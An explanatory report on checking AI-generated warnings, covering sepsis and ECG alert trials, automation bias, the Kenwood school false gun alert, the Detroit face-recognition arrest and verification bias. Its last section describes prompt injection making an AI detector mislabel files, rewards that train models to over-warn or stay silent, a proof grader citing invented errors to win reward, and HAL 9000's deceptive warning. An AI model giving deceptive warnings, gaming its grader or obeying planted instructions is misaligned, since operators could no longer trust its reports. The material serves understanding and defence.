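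Hospitals can't copy each other's alert thresholds, because the score that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's septic patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour without one. The lack of an alert for a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department is therefore not evidence that the patient doesn't have sepsis.

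Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. At ten minutes for each bedside check, that is between three and a half and six hours of a nurse's time. Muting further alerts on a patient for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the number of alerts, but those that remained were no more accurate. The researchers suggest a quick screen by the bedside nurse or a short team discussion to separate true alerts from false ones.

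TREWS still has better published results than the Epic model, though the results come from different patients and hospitals. Wong and colleagues place TREWS among the frontier systems, along with COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch. Many more US hospitals use Epic's model, so its weaknesses affect more people.

### Trials in which an alert sent someone to the patient

CONCERN, a system from Columbia University, calculates an hourly risk score for each patient from how often and when nurses record their observations, and displays it as green, yellow or red. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to visit more often and write more notes, sometimes well before the vital signs change.

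The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units of two health systems. The researchers assigned whole units at random, so everyone on a ward worked either with the score or without it. According to NEJM Clinician, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system detected deterioration almost two days earlier than traditional methods.

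It also reported that the average stay was more than half a day shorter, but the researchers have since corrected that estimate to about 4% shorter.

Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. This could mean that staff caught their decline in time, or that the score led staff to transfer patients who would have recovered anyway. The lower mortality favours the first explanation, but some of the transfers may have been unnecessary.

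Asking the nurse whether she is worried is not an independent check of a red CONCERN score, because the score already reflects the nurses' unease. To find out whether that unease is justified, the doctor has to examine the patient. The first Epic model also picked up what clinicians already suspected, but it was much less useful. This may be because its alerts reflected a doctor's suspicion and went to people who were already treating the patient, while CONCERN showed the nurses' unease to doctors who might not have known about it.

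Another trial tested AI warnings based on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients to two groups. In one group, the AI sent the doctor a report and a warning if the ECG suggested a high risk of death. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death was about 31% lower in the alert group.

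The warning named no disease, so the doctors had no specific diagnosis to confirm and had to look at the patient again to decide what was wrong. The trial does not show which of their actions helped. The same 39 doctors treated patients in both groups, so the trial would understate the benefit if the alerts taught them to watch all their patients more closely. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system.

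The same review describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which an AI checked ECGs for heart attacks. For emergency department patients, the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the AI's alerts and 96 without. Hospitals already have a set routine for this emergency, so an alert can start it straight away.

An alert for a weakly pumping heart had much less effect in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. An ultrasound scan of the heart is a good way to check such a warning, but receiving the AI's results did not lead doctors to order more scans. About 17% of patients had one either way, and mortality was also the same.

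The evidence for ward surveillance overall is weaker than these successes suggest. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 28 randomised trials and pooled the mortality results of the six most comparable.

| Type of surveillance | Odds of death compared with usual care | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
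| Predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

Every range includes both a large benefit and serious harm. The six trials covered 13,716 patients or stays in total and did not include CONCERN or the ECG mortality trial. Yin and colleagues left CONCERN out of the main comparison because it mixed intensive care with ordinary wards. The figure for predictive models comes from only two trials. In one of them, CoMET, staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with an AI display, which partly undid the randomisation.

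Predictive models as a class have no proven effect on deaths, although two large trials of particular systems found an effect. SCREEN, a large trial in Saudi Arabia, found lower mortality with a simpler, fixed-rule sepsis alert on hospital wards. Yin and colleagues advise hospitals to judge the whole process from measurement to treatment, including who has to respond to the alert, rather than choose a system by its type of algorithm.

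### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

A human check protects patients only if the human can disagree with the AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, who rated breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

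| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the AI was simulated. An AI in daily use should be wrong less often than three times in ten, which would mean fewer bad readings but might also make radiologists less watchful for those that remain.

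In a July 2026 study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team had ten readers examine mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they looked at those images slightly less thoroughly when using the AI.

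False marks did no such harm. When the AI had marked something on a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% without the AI. One explanation is that the AI gives each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, the marks scored 35 or less out of 100, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the patient dropped from six to two. Practice may have helped too, because everyone did the unaided round first.

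False AI marks can mislead less experienced readers more easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the cases with a false AI finding as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they could see its finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. A hospital that relies on junior staff to check its AI at night should expect less protection from false findings than senior specialists' results suggest.

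Chen's team suggests that manufacturers set their thresholds to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. The team also says manufacturers should avoid adding marks, because images with four or more took 34 seconds to read instead of 25. But with the same detector, a lower threshold always produces more marks.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors gave the right main diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

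The planted errors lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the cases where they appeared, assuming they did no damage in the other three. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Wrong advice does the most damage when it is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an AI more as its output became harder to verify. It also reports that AI explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

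### Reading before or after the AI

The mammogram study suggests that radiologists could miss fewer cancers if they recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's. Their unaided readings would have included most of the cancers the AI missed. To agree with the AI, a radiologist would then have had to cross out a recorded finding, which is harder to do than overlooking it in the first place. The drawback is that radiologists have to look at every image twice.

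In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied 70 clinicians diagnosing written cases and compared having an AI give its opinion before or after the clinician. In both orders, the AI then summarized where the two agreed and differed. Clinicians with conventional resources alone were right 75% of the time. With the AI, they were right 85% of the time when it went first and 82% when it went second, according to a summary of the study.

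The three-point gap doesn't justify always letting the AI go first. Groups of this size could easily differ that much by chance. An average over all cases also doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong, and those cases are the reason for the precaution.

In the trial, the AI tended to copy the clinician when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases described in The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, and 3% when it went first. A doctor learns very little from a second opinion that agrees for this reason. The software should withhold the doctor's diagnosis until the AI has recorded its own, since telling the AI to reason independently evidently doesn't work.

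### What override rates can show

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss or ignore it. At one large health system in 2023, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. In the cardiac arrest study, just over half of the alerts led to no reassessment or treatment within a day.

Even a perfect clinician would dismiss most alerts with a low PPV, so these figures are not alarming in themselves. Suppose 130 of 1,000 alerts are true, as they were in Michigan, and two hospitals each override 870, or 87%. If the first overrides exactly the false ones, it dismisses no septic patients. If the second overrides alerts without looking at the patients, it will dismiss about 113 of the 130 septic ones.

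An acknowledgement is equally unclear evidence that someone checked the patient. Someone may click a button to clear the screen without checking the patient, and a nurse who has just been at the bedside may see no need to click.

To decide whether an override was reasonable, reviewers have to go through the records. Nanji and colleagues did this for prescription warnings in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). The warnings came from conventional software, not AI. Prescribers overrode 53% of about 157,000 warnings, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

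The average hid wide variation between types of warning. Reviewers agreed with 92% of the overrides of allergy warnings but only 12% of the overrides of warnings about doses for patients with weak kidneys. Many allergy warnings concern old or doubtful entries in a patient's record. Prescribers overrode more than three-quarters of both types, so judged by override rate alone, they would have looked equally useless. A hospital that switched off its most ignored warnings could have lost one that doctors badly needed.

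For sepsis, reviewers would have to do the same with dismissed alerts, and should judge each dismissal without knowing what happened to the patient. A doctor can reasonably dismiss an alert on a patient who later becomes septic, or carelessly dismiss one on a patient who never does.

### The harm a check can do

A bedside examination takes time but does little harm, while the later steps can hurt patients. Blood tests require more needles and interrupt the sleep of people who are already weak. If staff took blood cultures from all 870 patients with false alerts in the example above, and skin bacteria contaminated 2% of the samples, about 17 patients would seem to have a bloodstream infection. Some would then get days of treatment for it.

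Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions, kidney damage and severe bowel infections, and their overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Doctors can start them provisionally and stop them once the results are in, but cultures are a less reliable check after the first dose because bacteria are less likely to grow in the sample. Staff should therefore take the cultures first, provided this does not delay urgent treatment.

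Delaying treatment for a check can also harm patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. If that is a relative increase, and about 10% of septic patients die, a one-hour delay for all 130 septic patients in the example would cause about half an extra death on average, and a three-hour delay would cause one or two. Treating all 1,000 patients immediately would avoid those deaths but give 870 people antibiotics for an infection they may not have.

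The estimate is rough, because patients who get treatment late differ in other ways from those who get it early, as they did in the TREWS study. It is also an average, and an hour's wait can harm someone in shock far more than someone with a slight fever and normal blood pressure. The first thing to check after a sepsis alert is therefore whether the patient can safely wait for the other checks.

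## After the check: passing on the result and keeping records

On the evening of 20 October 2025, three reviewers took about two minutes to cancel a false AI gun warning at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The cancellation did not stop other people from starting a police response. Seventeen minutes after the cancellation, police arrived and drew their guns on Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice.

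### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, a program that searches security camera images for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's own staff look at suspicious images first and forward the convincing ones. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that trained staff in its safety department should then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police if they validate it. Principals and other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". The district gives this timeline for the evening.

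| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

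Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the investigators found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators thought someone doing this on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

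Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on their allegations. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four, alleges on its page *Omnilert* that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the officer then forwarded it to the county police. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, adds from the complaint that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, and that they handcuffed and searched all four boys.

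The inspector general and the students agree on most of the sequence of events, but less on how bad the procedures were. The complaint accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The lawyers' press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), makes the narrower claim that the protocols were not good enough to stop a cancelled alert from leading to a police response. The evidence so far fits the narrower claim better, because the district had a procedure and its reviewers followed it.

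It is less clear whether the principal followed the rule. According to The Baltimore Banner, a district spokesperson first said yes, then explained that week that administrators should work directly with the central security staff. If the spokesperson could get the rule wrong, it is hard to blame a principal for being unsure of it while looking at a possible gun.

### How a cancelled warning kept going

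The warning and its cancellation were sent as separate messages. The warning came with a picture and a video, which held the principal's attention, while the cancellation was a line of text. If the principal forwarded a screenshot, as the lawsuit alleges, the problem got worse each time the warning was passed on, because a screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert.

By the time the first officer arrived, the warning had also become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention of its source or the checks on it. An officer who hears that would probably assume a witness had seen a gun. But a program had raised the warning, and three people had since looked at the image and decided there was no threat.

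WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers looking at the picture after the search, several of whom thought it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They already knew there was no gun, which makes a bag easier to see, so looking at the picture beforehand might not have prevented the incident. Omnilert's monitoring staff had viewed the image without knowing the answer and thought it showed a firearm. The company's spokesperson insisted afterwards that most people would still see one.

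The precinct sent officers even though the police department had access to the right answer throughout. One of the department's people had helped cancel the alert, and ten of the 15 recipients worked there.

The principal's call was also reasonable for someone who had missed the cancellation. In the cost model, an operator who fears a catastrophe should act even on a warning that is fairly unlikely to be true. A school that sends its principal a picture of a possible gun "for awareness" should therefore expect the principal to act on it. Anyone who receives the warning can call for a response, even if the procedure leaves that decision to someone else.

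### One status, one decision-maker and a reply

The simplest fix is to give each warning a single live status that everyone sees. The system would send a link to a page that shows whether the warning is under review, validated or cancelled, instead of sending a picture and later a correction. After a cancellation, the word "cancelled" would cover the picture. The inspector general similarly recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that they all see an alert in the same format. People can still take screenshots of an app, so the status and the time should be part of the image.

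Someone also needs clear authority to decide. Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, uses Omnilert too, but only its security team receives the alerts. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He said the district had had no false positives. But his team also handles students with toy weapons, so he probably counts those alerts as correct, and his claim is weak evidence of the software's accuracy. Sending alerts only to the security team does remove the route by which the Kenwood warning reached the police.

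Sending warnings to fewer people also makes it more likely that everyone learns of a cancellation. Suppose each person has a 95% chance of noticing one. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one person misses it and still believes the warning is about 54%. With three recipients, it is about 14%. The inspector general advised the district to review how many people receive alerts.

But a principal can do things that a distant security team can't, such as keeping students indoors. One compromise is to tell the principal that a warning is under review and ask for a temporary measure like this that causes little disruption, while the reviewers decide whether to call the police.

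The Lawyers' Committee recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. This makes sense for a principal who is looking at the same picture as the reviewers, but the rule needs an exception for new evidence. Following it would be dangerous for a principal who has seen a gun through the window or knows that a student made a threat that morning. Anyone with evidence the reviewers didn't have should call the police at once.

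A cancellation also needs a reply. Pilots repeat a controller's instruction over the radio so that the controller can hear whether they understood it. Similarly, a reviewer could treat a cancellation as unfinished until each recipient has acknowledged it, and phone anyone who hasn't. At Kenwood, the reviewers would have had 11 minutes to notice that the principal had not replied.

The most useful safeguard is probably a check just before the police act, because it works however the warning reached them. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. The check need not delay the response to a real shooting, since the dispatcher can send officers first, look up the status while they drive, and, if needed, call them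 off or tell them to approach calmly.

The district's first response relied mostly on people remembering the rules. It promised reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to contact senior safety or schools staff directly with any concerns. Staff and police received retraining in November 2025, and the district later said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations. Training is useful, but the investigators could not confirm that the original training had taken place, because nobody produced attendance logs. A status that is impossible to overlook would still work when someone forgets the rule.

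### Laws that require a check before action

The four students are seeking damages and asking the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. If they win, the county would be legally required to do roughly what the last few paragraphs describe.

The European Union has already passed a law requiring verification of a different kind of warning. Article 14(5) of its AI Act, reproduced in *Article 14*, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera footage with a database. It forbids the organisation using the system to act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in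 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, and it covers fields in which a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. It requires a basis in law, so a police force can't drop the second reviewer simply because it is busy.

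According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. The recital does not require them to look at different evidence, so the second check may not be independent of the first.

Suppose one reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If a second reviewer's errors were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But false matches come from software that searches for similar faces, so some will pair people who look very much alike. If 15% of false matches would fool anyone, and each reviewer's remaining errors are independent, both would still confirm about 15%. The second reviewer would then prevent only about a quarter of the first reviewer's mistakes. Asking where the person was at the time would be a much better second check.

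Article 14(5) would not have applied at Kenwood even if Maryland were in the EU, because Omnilert detects objects and does not identify people. A rule of this kind would not have helped much either, because the reviewers had already refused to confirm the warning.

### A face-recognition lead in Detroit

Many American police forces treat a face-recognition match as a lead, which can suggest whom to investigate but cannot justify an arrest by itself. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows how that rule can fail.

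Someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which suggested an old driving licence photo of Williams. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the state police sent the result to Detroit with a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. Detroit police arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

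The contractor who identified Williams in the line-up had never seen the thief, only the security video. The software had chosen Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, and a person comparing a row of photos with that video would tend to choose him for the same reason. On paper, the police had checked the lead with a witness, but the line-up repeated the software's comparison and added almost no evidence.

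An independent check was available because Williams had posted a video from his car on his way home from work, around the time of the theft. Nobody asked him before the arrest where he had been.

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before holding a line-up based on a match, they need other reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. This is stricter than the EU's two-person rule in the most important respect, because it requires a different kind of evidence and not just a second person to check the match. The city also agreed to audit its cases since 2017 in which officers had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. It could do this only where the files recorded how the suspect's name had first come up.

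### What to write down

The Kenwood case ended in Omnilert's system at 7:06 with a correct cancellation, and the district confirms that nobody took further action in that system. The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do". If the district judged its reviewers by those records alone, it would count this case as one of their successes, because the police response would appear only in another organisation's files.

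A useful record covers a warning from when the AI raised it to the final outcome. It includes the evidence the AI had, the score it gave and the time of the warning. It names who checked the warning, what they looked at, whether they already knew the AI's conclusion, what they decided and why. It also lists who received the result, when they acknowledged it, what anyone did about it and what they eventually found. Automatic logs can supply most of this, but a person usually has to record the reasons and the final outcome.

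Records should list what people found separately from whether they had to act. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County schools were false. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. These statements differ because some of the alerts that didn't require a call concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. If the district had recorded what each object turned out to be, anyone could work out the PPV under either definition.

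The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring staff had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Together the two figures mean that fewer than four in every 10,000 flagged objects led to a call to the police. According to the lawsuit, the software had given a 90% probability that there was a gun at Kenwood. Given this record, such a score can't be read as the chance that a warning is true.

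Records could also help test for racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that bias played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software showed none, since it analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. But a program that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes about objects in dark hands, for example because there is less contrast in poor light. To find out whether it does, the district would have to compare false alarm rates between groups of students. Davis also wondered whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Answering that would require a record of which cancelled alerts staff passed on, and about whom.

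### The misses that nobody inspects

None of the Baltimore County figures shows how many guns the cameras failed to detect. Occasionally a shooting reveals a missed gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself, as NewsChannel 5 reported. The school's Omnilert system was running, but according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, it issued no alert before the shooting began, and the company has said that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. If he had taken the gun home without firing it, the school's records would probably not show that the system had missed it.

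Most organisations inspect only the cases their system flags, so their records don't show the cases it missed. This is called verification bias, and it can make a mediocre detector look perfect. Suppose an AI system monitors 10,000 machines, of which 200 have a hidden fault. It flags 300 machines, and inspectors open only those, so any faults in the other 9,700 go unrecorded.

| | Faulty | Healthy |
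|---|---|---|
| Flagged and inspected | 120 | 180 |
| Not flagged and not inspected | 80 | 9,620 |

The inspectors see only the first row. They can calculate the PPV correctly, as 120 out of 300, or 40%. But every fault they know about came with a warning, so the hit rate seems to be 100%, when it is really 60%.

This can lead a manager into a bad decision. Suppose the manager raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the system now flags 100 machines, of which 70 are faulty. The number of missed faults grows from 80 to 130, but the inspectors don't know of any of them. The PPV rises to 70%, so the change looks like a pure improvement. If engineers then retrain the system on these records and label every uninspected machine as healthy, they will also teach it to overlook the faults it missed.

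The remedy is to inspect some machines that the system did not flag, chosen at random. With the original threshold, a random sample of 500 of the 9,700 unflagged machines would contain about four faulty ones. That is 0.8% of the sample, which suggests about 78 faults among all the unflagged machines. The estimated hit rate is then

120 / (120 + 78) = 61%

which is very close to the truth. A real sample might easily contain two faults or seven, so one estimate of this kind is rough. After finding four faults in 500 machines, the inspectors could say with 95% confidence only that the hit rate was between about 38% and 85%. With 16 faults in a sample of 2,000, the range would shrink to between about 49% and 73%.

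Finding no faults in the 500 machines would put an upper limit of about 0.6% (three divided by the sample size) on the true fault rate among unflagged machines. That still allows for up to 58 missed faults and a hit rate as low as 67%.

Inspectors can learn more from the same number of inspections by sampling some groups more heavily. Suppose 700 of the unflagged machines scored just below the threshold, where most of the misses probably are. The inspectors could open 250 of those and 250 of the other 9,000. Each fault found in the first group then represents 2.8 faulty machines, and each fault found in the second represents 36. The inspectors have to apply these weights before adding up the faults, or the total will be wrong.

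The method works only if the inspection finds the faults, because an inspection that misses three in ten will make the AI look better than it is. The sample also has to be random, since technicians who choose the machines themselves may pick the ones that are easy to open. Finally, the AI has to behave the same way whether or not it predicts an inspection.

Random sampling hardly works for guns in schools. If one student in 10,000 carried a gun on a given day, a school system would have to search about 30,000 students at random to find three, and the searches themselves would do harm. Instead, it could warn the police, have staff carry a replica past the cameras at an agreed time, and count how often the detection system detects it. This measures only how well the system detects staged guns in the places and light that the staff choose, but it would at least show which cameras are too far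 away.

### When the response hides the answer

When people act on a warning and the action works, it is hard to tell from the records whether the warning was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient never becomes septic, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have succeeded. Similarly, if a workshop finds no fault in a part replaced after a warning, the warning may still have been correct.

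Suppose 40 out of 100 warnings are true, so the PPV is 40%. Staff act on all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 events, so only ten happen. Someone who counts a warning as true only if the event follows will calculate a PPV of 10%, and would calculate zero if staff had prevented all 40 events. Someone who also assumes that staff prevented an event whenever none happened will calculate 100%.

The second mistake is more tempting for an organisation that has paid for the system. In the week after the Kenwood incident, a county councilman said that the school system and the police had shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes. Some of those examples may well be sound, but to judge them, an outsider would need to know what staff found when they reached the student. Finding a loaded gun in a bag is good evidence that the warning was true, but the fact that nothing bad happened afterwards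 is very little evidence.

The best protection is to collect the evidence before the response can change it. A technician can photograph a part before cleaning it, just as a nurse takes blood cultures before giving antibiotics. If the evidence would come too late or does not exist, an organisation can withhold the response to a random share of its warnings and count how many of the predicted events occur. This is acceptable only where waiting does little harm, as with a warning that a spare pump may need oil next month.

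## How a warning can be made to mislead

Most false warnings are errors, such as when a loose cable makes a healthy pump look faulty. A few are strategic, meaning that they appear because of the response they will bring, as when someone sets off a fire alarm to empty a building. That person would have no reason to set it off if nobody left, whereas a loose cable causes false alarms whether or not anyone reacts.

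The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a strategy. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, predicts that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts bring the unit inside, test it and find nothing wrong. HAL then proposes putting it back and letting it fail so that they can trace the fault. When one of the astronauts goes outside to refit it, HAL kills him.

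Before the killing, the astronauts had three possible explanations for the warning. The unit could have an intermittent fault that the test missed, HAL could have made a mistake, or HAL could have wanted someone outside the ship. The clean test makes a real fault less likely, but it can't distinguish a mistake from a lie, because a healthy unit would pass in either case. HAL's proposal to run the unit until it fails doesn't settle the question either, because it is a reasonable way to find an intermittent fault and also sends an astronaut outside.

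The difference matters because a PPV describes a system's past warnings, and a strategic warning may not resemble them. Someone who can fake only one warning would do best to choose a system with a good record. In the running example, an operator should act without a check when a warning has more than a 60% chance of being true, so a fake from a system with a PPV of 80% would get an immediate response. The faker can also choose a night when nobody is free to check.

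A warning can mislead because an outsider manipulates the system's inputs, because training rewards too many or too few warnings, or because the model pursues an aim of its own. There is good evidence about outsiders and training, but much less about models with their own aims.

### False data from outside

An outsider who can change a detector's inputs can cause a warning or prevent one. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) considers both for jet engines that airlines maintain according to a model's predictions. The airline loses flying time and pays for needless work if a healthy engine looks worn, while a worn engine that looks healthy may fail in flight.

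An attacker can try to make a warning misleading by slightly changing sensor readings. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (2019) examines attacks whose changes are small enough to pass the usual test for faulty data. The researchers applied two such attacks to data from simulated jet engines and measured the effect on three models that estimate how long an engine will last. A simulation can't show how hard these attacks would be on a real aircraft, where the attacker would first need access to the sensors, the network or the software.

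False data defeats any check that uses the same data, whether it comes from an attacker or a broken thermometer. But an attacker can choose which readings to alter. If two independent sensors each give a false reading once in 1,000 flights, both will do so on the same flight about once in a million flights. That estimate doesn't apply if an attacker can reach both sensors.

Language models are also vulnerable as detectors because they read emails, log entries and code that outsiders wrote. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, for example to report a file as harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with 1,810 such attacks from the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.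 The attacks aimed at goals such as stealing data, so the rate for false warnings could differ.

### Flooding the analysts

Flooding a security team with false alerts can work even if nobody believes the alerts. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) explains how an attacker sends traffic that imitates known attacks, and the detector raises an alert for each imitation. The detector may then exceed its capacity and lose alerts, or the analyst may no longer be able to pick out the real attack.

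*RADAMS* (2021) models how such a flood affects an analyst's attention. The attacker mixes feints with real attacks. New alerts distract the analyst, who may switch to them before finishing the current one. Even a full inspection may not show whether an alert was a feint. Unresolved alerts go back into the queue, so one feint can take up time more than once. *RADAMS* is a mathematical model and does not measure real analysts, but the students in the plant experiments also checked less when they had more to do.

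Even a small number of feints can do a lot of harm. In the queue example, adding nine feints to ten ordinary warnings a day would raise the average delay from 48 minutes to a full working day. If one of the original ten warnings was true, the PPV would also fall from 10% to about 5%. A manager who saw only the falling PPV might raise the detector's threshold, which could help the attacker's real intrusion go unnoticed.

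The people who sent worthless reports to curl for the bounty caused a similar backlog, though they wanted money and not a distraction.

### Rewards for warning too much or too little

Training can produce misleading warnings without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns to give whatever warnings the grader rewards, whether or not they help an operator.

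Suppose a detector earns A points for a true warning, loses B for a false one and gets nothing for silence. If a piece of code has a probability p of containing a flaw, a warning about it earns an average of

p × A − (1 − p) × B

If a model gains A points for a true warning, loses B points for a false one, and scores zero for silence, warning raises its expected score only when the probability p that the flaw is real is above B / (A + B). With one point for a true warning and no penalty for a false one, warning raises the expected score even when the code is almost certainly sound. With a penalty of nine points, it does so only when p is above 90%, so the model learns to stay silent about a flaw that is 80% likely.

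A penalty of C points for staying silent about a real flaw lowers the threshold for warning to B / (A + B + C). In the running example, a warning is worth checking once it has about a 1% chance of being true. To make the detector warn at that level, C would have to be 890 points. If the developer set C to 10 instead, the detector would stay silent about any flaw less than 45% likely.

Training can also produce misleading warnings when it rewards a model only for its verdict and not for its reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns to grade mathematical proofs. When a proof was flawed, the model could earn the full reward by giving the right grade while citing errors that did not exist. The developers therefore trained another model to check whether the cited errors were real, and used its verdicts in the grader's training. Even when a fault is real, a warning with an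 invented reason can mislead an inspector, who looks in the wrong place, finds nothing and may dismiss the warning.

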